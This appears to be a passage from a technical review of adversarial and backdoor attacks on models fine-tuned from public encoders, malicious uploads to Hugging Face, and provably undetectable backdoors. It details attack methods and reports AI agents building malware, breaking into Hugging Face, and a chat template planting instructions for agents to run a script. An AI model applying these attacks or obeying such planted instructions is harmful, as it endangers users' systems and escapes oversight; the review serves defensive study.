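Let *s* be the source, *t* the target, *x* the altered photograph and *T* the function that gives an image's values at the chosen layer. The attacker minimises

distance between *T*(*x*) and *T*(*t*), while distortion between *x* and *s* < *P*.

The distortion measure, DSSIM, estimates how different two images look to a person, from 0 for identical images to 1. *P* is the budget. A strict limit is awkward to optimise, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised

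distance + λ × max(distortion − *P*, 0)².

The penalty is zero within the budget. For faces the budget was 0.003, so an image with a distortion of 0.005 exceeds it by 0.002, and the square of that is only 0.000004. λ therefore has to be very large for the limit to have any effect. The search took about two minutes per image on one graphics card.

The attack works because each layer receives only what the previous layer passes on. If the altered photograph produced exactly the same values as the target at the last frozen layer, the later layers would give the same output for both, however the developer had trained them. In practice the match is only approximate, so the attack sometimes fails. *BadEncoder* exploits the same dependence but changes the encoder instead of the image.

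When Wang and colleagues altered images until the public model misclassified them, fewer than 0.3% also fooled the retrained system. These images had crossed boundaries between the public model's classes, which the retrained system no longer has. *Smart App Attack* (2022) reports a similar weakness in attacks that rely on the public network's class boundaries. In tests on flower classifiers built on three public networks, its own attack succeeded at least 2.3 times as often as one of this kind.

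### How retraining affects the attack

For each system, Wang and colleagues chose the form of retraining that gave the best accuracy. They then attacked the system with 1,000 pairs of images, using only source images that it had classified correctly. When any wrong answer counted as a success, they gave the search five possible targets and kept the closest match.

| System | Frozen layers | Clean accuracy | ASR, chosen class | ASR, any wrong class |
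|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.2% | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 95.6% | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack was less successful where developers had retrained more layers, but the four systems also differed in task, distortion budget and, in some cases, network. Attacking different layers of the same system gives better evidence. For traffic signs, the attack worked best at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Later layers had changed during retraining, so the public model no longer predicted their values well. For faces, the ASR for a chosen class was at least 88.4% at layer 13 and above but only 1.2% at layer 10 and below. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which an attacker can hardly match without visibly changing the image.

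The 100% rate for irises is less impressive than it looks, because that system was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance would probably have produced a wrong answer. The rate stayed near 100% whichever layer the researchers attacked.

Retraining every layer does not guarantee protection either. Wang and colleagues built a classifier for ants and bees by following a PyTorch tutorial. The attack success rate was 88.0% with only the last layer retrained and 87.4% with all layers retrained. Retraining all layers probably made little difference because it ran for only 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate, which hardly changed the weights. Protection therefore seems to depend more on how much the weights change than on how many layers the developer retrains. With only two classes, though, the attacker just needs to cause an error, which is easier than making a system choose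 a particular face out of 65.

### Finding out which public model a system uses

Keeping the name of the public model secret gives limited protection. If the developer retrained only the last layer, the system's scores for an image are

scores = *W* × features + *b*,

where *W* and *b* are the weights the developer trained. For each public model, an attacker can search for an image that makes all the features zero, using the same method as before with zeros as the target. A system built on that model then returns only *b*, whose entries are all similar. A system built on another model returns the usual uneven scores.

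Wang and colleagues measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. Across seven systems, the coefficient was below 0.06 when the image matched the public model and above 0.44 when it did not. The test could also distinguish two releases of Google's InceptionV3. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower systems, where developers had retrained more than the last layer, but those systems were also harder to attack.

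The researchers then followed tutorials from Google and Microsoft. Google's tutorial retrained only the last layer by default, and the attack succeeded in 96.5% of cases. Microsoft's retrained every layer by default. When the researchers changed it to retrain only the last layer, the attack succeeded in 99.4% of cases. For ethical reasons, they did not attack any company's deployed system, so the experiments show that standard methods produced vulnerable systems in 2018, but not how many products were vulnerable.

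### One perturbation for many systems

The feature-matching attack needs a new calculation for each image. Later researchers looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of small pixel changes that causes errors when added to almost any image. An attacker could compute it once, before the developer chooses a task. *Headless Horseman* (2020) had already shown that an attacker doesn't need the victim's list of classes. Its attack used only the feature extractor and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

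Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, computed universal perturbations from pre-trained models alone and tried them on ten tasks for which developers might fine-tune those models. They aimed at the first layer, because they had found that early layers change least during fine-tuning. For a perturbation δ, they maximised

average of |*f*₁(*x* + δ)|²,

where *f*₁(*x* + δ) is the first layer's output for the altered image. This floods the network with strong signals that hide the useful ones. No pixel could change by more than 5% of the range from black to white. The researchers also used images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that the perturbation would not depend too much on the original training data.

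The systems fine-tuned from two convolutional networks misclassified an average of 72.2% and 77.8% of the altered images, and those fine-tuned from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, misclassified 95.3%. The best of the older methods in the comparison averaged 59.3%, 69.3% and 77.7%. These percentages include images that the systems would have misclassified even without the alterations, so they are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Error rates also varied widely between tasks, from 11.4% to 95.0% for one of the convolutional networks.

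An attack that fools the public model more often than another attack can fool the model's fine-tuned descendants less often. One older method caused errors on 94.6% of images in the original model but on only 59.4% after fine-tuning. The simplest version of the first-layer attack caused errors on 37.4% of images in the original model and about 67% after fine-tuning. Ban and Dong explain this by comparing the directions in which different images push the perturbation during the search. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for the first-layer attack and almost zero for the older method. A direction that works for many images is more likely to work for images from a task the attacker has never seen.

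The attack by Wang and colleagues failed at early layers because it aimed to imitate a particular face, which requires many precise changes at an early layer. Disrupting the layer does not require such changes, so these results are consistent with theirs.

Further fine-tuning can make a system more vulnerable to this kind of attack. In one test, Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model to sort photographs into ten classes. After five passes over the data, accuracy was 95.4% on clean images and 55.0% on altered ones. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy on clean images was 1.6 points higher, but accuracy on altered images had fallen to 29.0%. A developer who kept the version with the best accuracy on clean images would choose the less robust one.

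Attackers may not need the public model's training data. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports better overall results than Ban and Dong's method on six encoders, using images from an unrelated collection. Most of this work only tries to cause errors. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if the system gives the answer the attacker intended. An attacker needs that kind of control to open a door, for example, but not to blind a camera.

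### CLIP encoders and vision-language models

Ban and Dong's attacker has the exact model from which the victim's system descends. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, dropped this assumption for CLIP, which supplies images to many vision-language models (language models that accept pictures). They computed one perturbation on a collection of public CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others. For each encoder *f*, the perturbation had to make the altered image's features as unlike the original's as possible, so they minimised

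average of *s*(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*x*)),

where *s* is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity. No pixel could change by more than 12 of 255 brightness levels.

Using every encoder at every step would be slow, so the search picks those that the perturbation has not yet fooled. Each encoder gets the score

recent similarity + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of selections so far and *n*ᵢ the number of times the search has picked this encoder. The second term makes sure that none is forgotten. After 1,000 selections, it adds 1.18 to the score of an encoder picked 10 times but only 0.37 to one picked 100 times. With a collection of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 days of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 8.0 days for using all of them.

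The size of the collection made the most difference. The average attack success rate on the nine unseen encoders rose from 48.4% with one encoder in the collection to 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Choosing encoders at random from the 16, rather than by score, still gave 66.9%. Huang and colleagues define success as the share of the original accuracy that the perturbation destroys, so a 75.6% success rate would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 20%. The unseen encoders had some relation to those in the collection. For example, one was trained with MetaCLIP, and the large collection also contained a MetaCLIP encoder.

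The perturbation was less effective on complete vision-language models. The table shows how much of their original score they lost with the 64-encoder version.

| Model | Describing photographs (MSCOCO) | Answering questions (OK-VQA) | Answering questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
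| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The researchers computed the perturbation without using these models or their encoders. MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0% on VizWiz, so an attack on the encoder does not always change the final answer.

An attacker who has the victim's own encoder can use less computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the encoder and ignores the much larger language model behind it. The attack needed far less memory and time and remained effective against several models.

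The attack is much harder when the encoders differ. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that a perturbation must disturb the victim's encoder, and that the disturbance must then change what the language model writes. They divided images into patches and compared the 20% that mattered most to each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.156 between CLIP and SigLIP, a related encoder, and 0.112 between CLIP and LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder. Two random selections would score about 0.111, because they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. The patches that matter most to an encoder on its own are therefore a poor guide to what the whole system uses.

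Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack by having another model describe the image and concentrating the changes on the parts the description mentions. If the description is "a dog on a lawn", the dog gets most of the changes. The improved attack worked better than earlier encoder attacks on both open and commercial models, and it needed no trial queries to the victim model. So differences between encoders make attacks harder, but attackers can partly overcome them.

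### Shortcuts and under-trained tokens

A universal perturbation acts much like the trigger of a backdoor, although nobody planted one. Networks can also acquire such weaknesses from recognisable patterns in their training data. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. In their example, a model trained on images where cows always appear on grass learns to associate grassy backgrounds with cows.

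Suppose such a model labels 2% of horses on sand as cows, but 60% of horses on grass. In backdoor terminology, grass would be a trigger with an attack success rate of 60% and a false triggering rate of 2%. An attacker could exploit the shortcut by photographing a horse on grass.

In Reese and colleagues' programme, teams examined natural trojans in both traditional networks and language models. For traditional networks, they first looked for candidate weaknesses and then probed them with patches, small patterns placed on the image. They concluded that attackers may be able to exploit natural trojans just like planted ones. A backdoor detector can therefore flag a model nobody has tampered with, although some detection methods can also help developers find and repair ordinary flaws.

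A high rate of wrong answers on marked images does not by itself prove that a natural trojan exists. The unmodified CLIP that Jia and colleagues tested classified many images of house numbers with a white square as the attacker's class, but it may have done the same without the square. Only a comparison with the unmarked images would show whether the square made a difference.

Huang and colleagues found another sign that ordinary training data creates these weaknesses. Many of their universal perturbations looked like buildings mixed with meaningless text, but those made using encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures. The patterns therefore seem to reflect what the encoders learned, even if a person would not guess their effect. For example, CLIP encoders associated the building-like patterns with unrelated things such as cheese.

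A language model's vocabulary may contain tokens that rarely appear in the network's training data, because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the network on another. Training barely adjusts the vectors for these "glitch tokens", and a model that receives one may produce unrelated text or may fail to repeat the token. Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the published weights of many language models for vectors that looked under-trained, then tested the candidates with prompts, and found such tokens in a wide range of models. An attacker can run the same search on a public model but does not choose how the model responds to the tokens, so they are better suited to disrupting a system than to controlling it.

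Land and Bartolo's scanner, Magikarp, missed Liu and colleagues' harmful tokens, probably because it is designed to find undertrained vectors rather than carefully calculated ones.

### Shared components and simultaneous failure

Farmers who all grow the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. The monoculture argument applies this idea to AI, where one flaw in a widely shared component can make all the systems that use it fail at once. Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison with popular software libraries, where a lack of variety has increased the damage from a single vulnerability.

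Sharing a component can make systems fail together even if it doesn't make failures more frequent. Suppose an altered image has a 10% chance of fooling each of ten systems. On average it fools one system, whether or not they share anything. The chance that it fools all ten is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the systems fail only together. A bank that uses a second system to check the first would lose most of its protection if the two failed only together.

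To measure this effect, researchers would have to test the same images on several systems and compare the rate of shared failures with the rate expected by chance. High attack success rates alone don't establish the effect, because two systems that each fail on 75% of the altered images will both fail on about 56% even if their failures are independent. The averages that Huang and colleagues report therefore show that one attack can harm many systems, but not how much more often than chance those systems fail on the same image.

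Still, their results extend the monoculture argument, because the perturbation worked on encoders from different publishers and with different architectures. A developer who replaces one CLIP encoder with another may therefore gain little variety. Architecture does matter, since perturbations computed on older convolutional encoders worked poorly against vision transformers, though transfer in the other direction was better.

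Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the argument. A shared starting point helped little against the flower system of Wang and colleagues, where the chosen-class attack succeeded in 1.1% of cases. The low overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that even systems with related encoders can rely on different parts of an image. A widely used component also attracts more researchers who look for its flaws, but a repair does not automatically reach systems already fine-tuned from the old version, so their developers would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

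### Defences and their costs

*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a review of attacks on retrained models, recommends changing the feature extractor considerably, so that the attacker can no longer rely on a copy of the original. Full retraining is the simplest way to try this, but it can reduce accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, switching from retraining only the last layer to full retraining lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 75.9% for faces and from 88.3% to 81.7% for irises. For flowers, it raised accuracy from 43.6% to 95.6%, because the new task differed so much from the old one. Developers with little data and a task close to the original would lose the most accuracy, and they are also the most likely to freeze the encoder.

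Wang and colleagues tested two other defences. The first drops a random share of the pixels before classification, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. Dropping pixels disturbs the small, precise changes that the attack depends on. The second retrains the system to classify correctly while keeping its internal values at least a set distance from those of the public model.

| System and defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, chosen class | ASR, any wrong class |
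|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no defence | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, about 40% of pixels dropped | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.5% |
| Faces, retrained to differ | 95.7% | 30.9% | 91.5% |
| Irises, no defence | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Irises, 2% of pixels dropped | 51.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained to differ | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.8% |

Both defences made it much harder to impersonate a particular person, but neither did much against an attacker who only wants the system to be wrong. Dropping pixels needs no retraining, which is convenient for systems already in use. However, it ruined the iris system, and an attacker can prepare for it by also dropping pixels during the search.

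Retraining the system to differ from the public model lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on faces and raised it on irises. It also hid which public model the system was built on. The main drawback was that training the face system took two hours instead of a few minutes. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way around this defence, because the attacker lacks the developer's data and cannot reproduce the changes. They did not test it against universal perturbations, which rely less on precise knowledge of the victim system.

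Another possibility is to build several systems on different public models and let them vote. Wang and colleagues proposed this but did not test it, and they noted that other researchers had already fooled such a group by attacking all its members together. Huang and colleagues succeeded on unseen encoders, which suggests that a vote among several CLIP variants would offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

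Developers can also make the encoder itself more robust through adversarial training, which adds altered images with the correct answers to the training data. This slows training and often lowers accuracy on clean images. It may also protect only against the types of perturbation used in training. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training did not make encoders robust to other types, such as a conspicuous patch instead of faint changes across the whole image.

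A developer who downloads an encoder usually cannot repeat its original training. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tries to add robustness during fine-tuning instead, for developers with limited computing power. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also avoids repeating the original training, but lets the developer change the structure of the finished model. As its title indicates, it aims to avoid the usual loss of accuracy. Both papers address attackers who want to cause an error of any kind, and the defences of Wang and colleagues were weakest against such attackers.

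## Scans and incidents on public model hubs

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described above on systems they had set up themselves. Scans of public hubs and incident reports give an idea of what real attackers do. Most attackers caught so far used a model's page to get malicious software onto somebody's machine, and a few changed a model's outputs through its chat template. The large scans did not check model weights for backdoors, so it is much harder to tell how common those are.

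### What the scans looked for

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues conducted the earliest survey, comparing eight hubs they found through Google. Anyone could upload a model to Hugging Face, while five hubs restricted contributions and two carried only models from the companies that ran them. The researchers looked at the hubs' security features and tested whether 239 models on Hugging Face were as accurate as their publishers claimed. They did not search for malware or count cases of abuse, but they remarked that abuse of pre-trained models appeared rare compared with abuse of ordinary software, and that they expected it to increase.

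Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, did count them. Their program, MalHug, ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese finance company Ant Group. It works in four steps:

1. It unpacks a model file and translates any stored instructions into readable code without running them.
2. It flags functions that can run commands, open network connections or read files.
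3. It traces whether information such as the user's login name could flow from where the code reads it to a function that sends it away.
4. It compares the code with written patterns of known attacks.

The researchers then reviewed MalHug's results by hand. Among 705,991 models they found 91 malicious ones, 76 in pickle and related formats and 15 in files for Keras, a library whose models can contain custom code. They also found nine malicious scripts that came with datasets. They had no collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so they could not measure how many it missed. MalHug also treated files in GGUF, the format for quantised models, as safe because opening one is not supposed to run any code.

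*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure to attack by examining five hubs for models that come with their own Python code, which runs during loading if the user allows it. Most of this code could be legitimate, so the number of these models does not measure the number of attacks.

JFrog, which sells a model scanner, has published several counts of malicious models. In early 2024 it found roughly 100 uploads that did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them. Most looked like harmless demonstrations, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) reports that a later JFrog study found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. A JFrog press release reports a fivefold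 increase in malicious models in 2024, but SiliconANGLE (2025), writing about the same study, reports a 6.5-fold increase.

The largest scan with an exact repository count took place on 26 November 2026 and covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, all in GGUF format. Düzgün (2026) describes the scan in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the website Malspark. Düzgün looked for chat templates with hidden instructions and for programs concealed in parts of a GGUF file that runtime libraries skip.

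| Scan | Models examined | What counted as a find | Models found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 | Harmful code in model files, including some demonstrations | 91 | 129 |
| JFrog | More than 1 million | Malicious code | 400 | Under 400 |
| Protect AI, by May 2026 | More than 4 million | "Unsafe or suspicious issues" | 51,700 | Under 13,000 |
| Malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | Harmful templates and hidden programs in GGUF files | 5 | 1.5 |

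Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, reported about 352,000 issues in total, or almost seven for each affected model (The Next Web, 2026).

### Why the counts cannot be compared

The highest rate in the table is thousands of times the lowest, but all four could be correct because the scans counted different things. For example, Malspark's scan would not have counted a pickle file that steals passwords, and MalHug would not have counted a harmful chat template. Malspark's result therefore does not mean that malicious models had become rarer since 2024.

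These rates also depend on the denominator. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Malspark's scan covered 572,184 chat templates. Its five finds amount to 8.7 per million templates, nearly six times the rate per repository. MalHug's total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, and excluding these raises its rate from 129 to 159 per million.

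A warning is also much weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. JFrog claims that more than 96% of the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan marked as unsafe were false alarms. JFrog has a commercial interest in this figure, but MalHug's results are similar. Calls to getattr, a common Python function that fetches part of an object by name, made up 91.2% of the function calls MalHug flagged as suspicious, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use among them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

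Even people who have read a model's code may disagree about whether it is malicious. MalHug's 91 malicious models include ten, all from one account, that connected the user's machine to servers in countries such as Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The publisher had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. Zhao and colleagues counted them because the connections worked. In one of JFrog's examples of a missed threat, the model only opens the Windows calculator. JFrog describes the intent as clearly malicious, although it admits that the command seems harmless and only proves that others could run. A stricter definition would exclude that model. Applying a stricter definition to JFrog's early count reduces it from about 100 to 10.

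The date of a scan also affects what it finds. The two most downloaded models in Malspark's scan had clean templates until 26 November, the day of the scan, so a check one day earlier would have missed them. The scan also could not find the malicious models in 13 repositories from another campaign, because Hugging Face had disabled those repositories two days before.

Most of those who report these finds sell or promote a scanner. JFrog sells one, Düzgün promotes a free one called gguf-radar, and Verma and Patel recommend a product of their employer, Trend Micro. This gives them a reason to use broad definitions and alarming headlines, but it doesn't make their findings wrong. Outsiders can check the code and file hashes they publish.

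### What real attackers did

Düzgün's five models came from two accounts. The first, Mir2k, was behind the attack mentioned earlier that combined an altered template with a hidden Windows program. According to ThreatRoundup, the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected soon. It uploaded real models to the other two with clean templates, then changed the templates four days later. Anyone who ran the printed command installed a program that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take webcam pictures.

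The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction ordering an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same method in the laboratory, but this trigger was one that almost every user would type sooner or later. Düzgün's scan did not recover everything the script would have downloaded, so the attack's final purpose is unknown.

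In the other cases, the attackers wanted to run code on the user's machine and used the model mostly as bait. In May 2026, somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, and told users to run an accompanying script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script pretended to load a model while it fetched a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. Six repositories under another account contained almost the same script.

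In November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent had built malicious models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog has high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, an offensive hacking tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It is unknown who directed the agent. It uploaded a supposed Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys from any server that loaded them with custom code allowed. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. A second model, uploaded after five hours, contained no weights, but Hugging Face did not flag it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were fake models, and nine contained malformed files that the agent used to probe how a tokenizer loads.

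The fake Qwen2 models did the most demonstrable damage. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 repositories under seven accounts. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If they allowed the model's own code to run, the code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the most popular one because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code did. One copy was still online when the article appeared on 31 October.

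*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a self-published report, describes a fake Qwen2 model, a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker control of the machine that loaded it. At two bytes per weight, a file that size can hold about 5,000 weights, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. The file size was enough to show that the model was fake, but people or programs downloaded it 108 times in three days.

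| Case | Where the attack sat | Downloads | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Chat template and a program after the weights | 1,946 | None reported |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Chat template | 482 | None reported |
| Fake privacy filter, May 2026 | Script supplied with the model | About 244,000, probably inflated | None reported |
| AI agent's models, November 2026 | Loading code, pickle files and template | Not reported | None found |
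| Fake Qwen2 models, from September 2026 | Loading code | More than 32,000 | Mining income and affected machines |

### Downloads are not victims

Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and many people never run what they download. Running one of these models was harmless unless the user ran the printed command or had given an agent access to the command line. The copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but lacked the template that would start it. The total of 2,428 is therefore an upper limit on the number of people who downloaded the five models directly from the hub, and the number whose machines the attackers took over could be zero.

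Attackers can also inflate download counts, so developers who treat them as a sign of trustworthiness can be misled. The fake privacy filter reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a number HiddenLayer considers almost certainly artificial. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The apparent popularity put the fake at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, where real users could find it.

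Besides more than 32,000 downloads, the Qwen2 campaign left direct evidence that the attack worked on somebody's hardware. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, which is not much for that many downloads. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

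Some attackers use a hub only for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware and stolen data on Hugging Face. Developers could become victims without downloading a model, so the case should be counted as hub abuse, not as a malicious model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

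An intruder who controlled the hub itself could change a model that thousands of developers already trust, which would be much worse than uploading a fake. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets, hosted applications or its wider software supply chain.

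There is no sign that the break-in altered a hosted model, but that assurance came from the affected company soon after the attack. Comparing the hosted files with copies made before the break-in would provide stronger evidence and would also detect changes to the weights.

### Backdoors in the weights

None of these surveys and incident reports confirms a hostile backdoor in published weights, but none of the scans was designed to find one. The attackers hid their instructions in code, scripts and templates. MalHug reads code and doesn't test how a model responds to inputs. Düzgün's tool rebuilds a suspicious GGUF file with a clean template but keeps the same weights, so any backdoor in them would remain. JFrog's scanner comes closest, because it tries to detect backdoors in the architecture of models in ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between programs. Those backdoors consist of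 added operations, which a scanner can read, rather than trained weights.

The word "backdoor" can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In reports on malware, it usually means a way into a machine rather than a change to a model's weights. The Next Web, for instance, writes that JFrog and the company ReversingLabs found models containing "hidden backdoors". According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the two models that ReversingLabs found gave an attacker access to the machine. Their weights may have been normal. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* uses "malicious AI model" for both kinds of attack, although it separates them in its examples and mainly discusses embedded code.

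Verma and Patel warn specifically about backdoors in weights, but none of their four case studies clearly involves one. One concerns malicious uploads, another a hijacked software library, and a third harmful prompts. The fourth comes closest, with models altered through weaknesses in online storage for software packages, but they name neither an affected model nor a trigger.

Researchers have planted flaws in models they published, such as the harmless language-switching trigger in Gaperon. In PoisonGPT (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and uploaded it under a name almost identical to the original publisher's. These demonstrations show that a hub will host altered weights, but not how often people upload them with hostile intent.

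Hostile weight backdoors may simply be rare. Stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency makes money at once, while a backdoor makes money only if somebody builds a useful system on the model and the trigger reaches that system. The attacker also has to offer a model good enough for people to adopt, and most uploads attract almost no users. Several attackers in these cases did not include a working model. This argument is strongest for criminals who want quick money and weaker for a government or competitor that wants lasting access to one organisation and can wait.

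Backdoors in model weights may also exist on public hubs without anyone having noticed. A backdoored model's wrong answer looks like any other mistake, whereas investigators can read malicious code and look for traces such as an unknown process or a connection to a strange server. Template attacks suggest that a lack of reported attacks may only mean that nobody has searched for them. According to Düzgün, the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues measured how well they work in early 2026. After reading the templates across the whole hub, Düzgün found a real attack that combined an altered template with a program hidden in the model file, and knew of no earlier public report of one.

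Confirming a hostile backdoor would be difficult even with a suspicious model at hand. An investigator would first have to find a trigger that works reliably, then show that somebody planted it, since ordinary training also produces patterns that make models fail. Comparing the model with the one it was derived from could help, but many uploads differ from the original in every weight for harmless reasons. The investigator would also need evidence of intent, which may exist only outside the model file.

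A short calculation shows how much a clean result would be worth. Suppose a share *r* of models has a backdoor and a test detects a share *s* of them without false alarms. The chance of finding none among *n* randomly chosen models is

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nrs*).

If a test that detects a share *s* of backdoors finds none in *n* models, one could say with 95% confidence that the share of models with backdoors, *r*, is below about 3/(*ns*), because the chance of finding none falls to 5% when *nrs* is about 3. For a test that detects half of all backdoors and finds none in 1,000 models, the limit would be 0.6%. Applied to the 3.27 million repositories in Malspark's scan, that would still allow almost 20,000 models with backdoors. Lowering the limit to 129 per million, the rate at which MalHug found malicious code, would require testing about 46,500 models and finding no backdoors. The scans so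 far set no such limit because they did not test any models for weight backdoors.

A random sample would also consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. Testing the 2,875 models that received about half the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample would be a smaller job and cover far more users, but it would miss an obscure model that an attacker prepared for one company.

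## What has been proved about hiding and removing backdoors

Testing more models would help only if some test can recognise a backdoor in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can recognise every backdoor if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Other researchers have since proved that a defender can sometimes block or remove a backdoor without recognising it in the weights.

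### A network that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell approvals by telling customers which insignificant digits of their application to change. The main theorem is that the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and the bank cannot discover it by querying the model. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

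The construction starts with a simpler backdoor, in which the network checks *n* yes-or-no conditions on the input, such as whether a certain group of values contains an odd number of positive ones. A random input meets all the conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If *n* is 128, someone who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have a chance of about one in 10²⁰ of activating the backdoor. But anyone who can read the network can read the conditions and use the backdoor.

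A digital signature prevents this. The attacker creates two keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message, and the verification key can only check whether a signature belongs to a message. The network contains only the verification key. Each input has three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and *n* bits σ with room for a signature. If *h* is the original classifier, the backdoored one outputs

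*y*, if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*),

*h*(*w*, *y*, σ), otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the company sets *y* to "approve", signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into the remaining bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the application and requires exact control over them, which is easy with an online form.

The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so any efficient program the bank used to tell them apart by querying them would have to forge a signature. Having the weights would not help, because they contain the verification key, not the signing key. A customer who has bought one approval also cannot make another, because the signature is valid only for that application.

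### Undetectable by queries and undetectable in the weights

Someone who can read the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check, and would then know about the backdoor without being able to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore distinguish black-box undetectability, where the defender can only query the model, from white-box undetectability, where the defender has the architecture and all the weights.

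Both definitions compare an honest training procedure with the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient program *A*, the difference

|P(*A* flags an honest model) − P(*A* flags a backdoored model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models would flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its warnings would be worthless. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, so the definition does not rule out detectors that take impossibly long.

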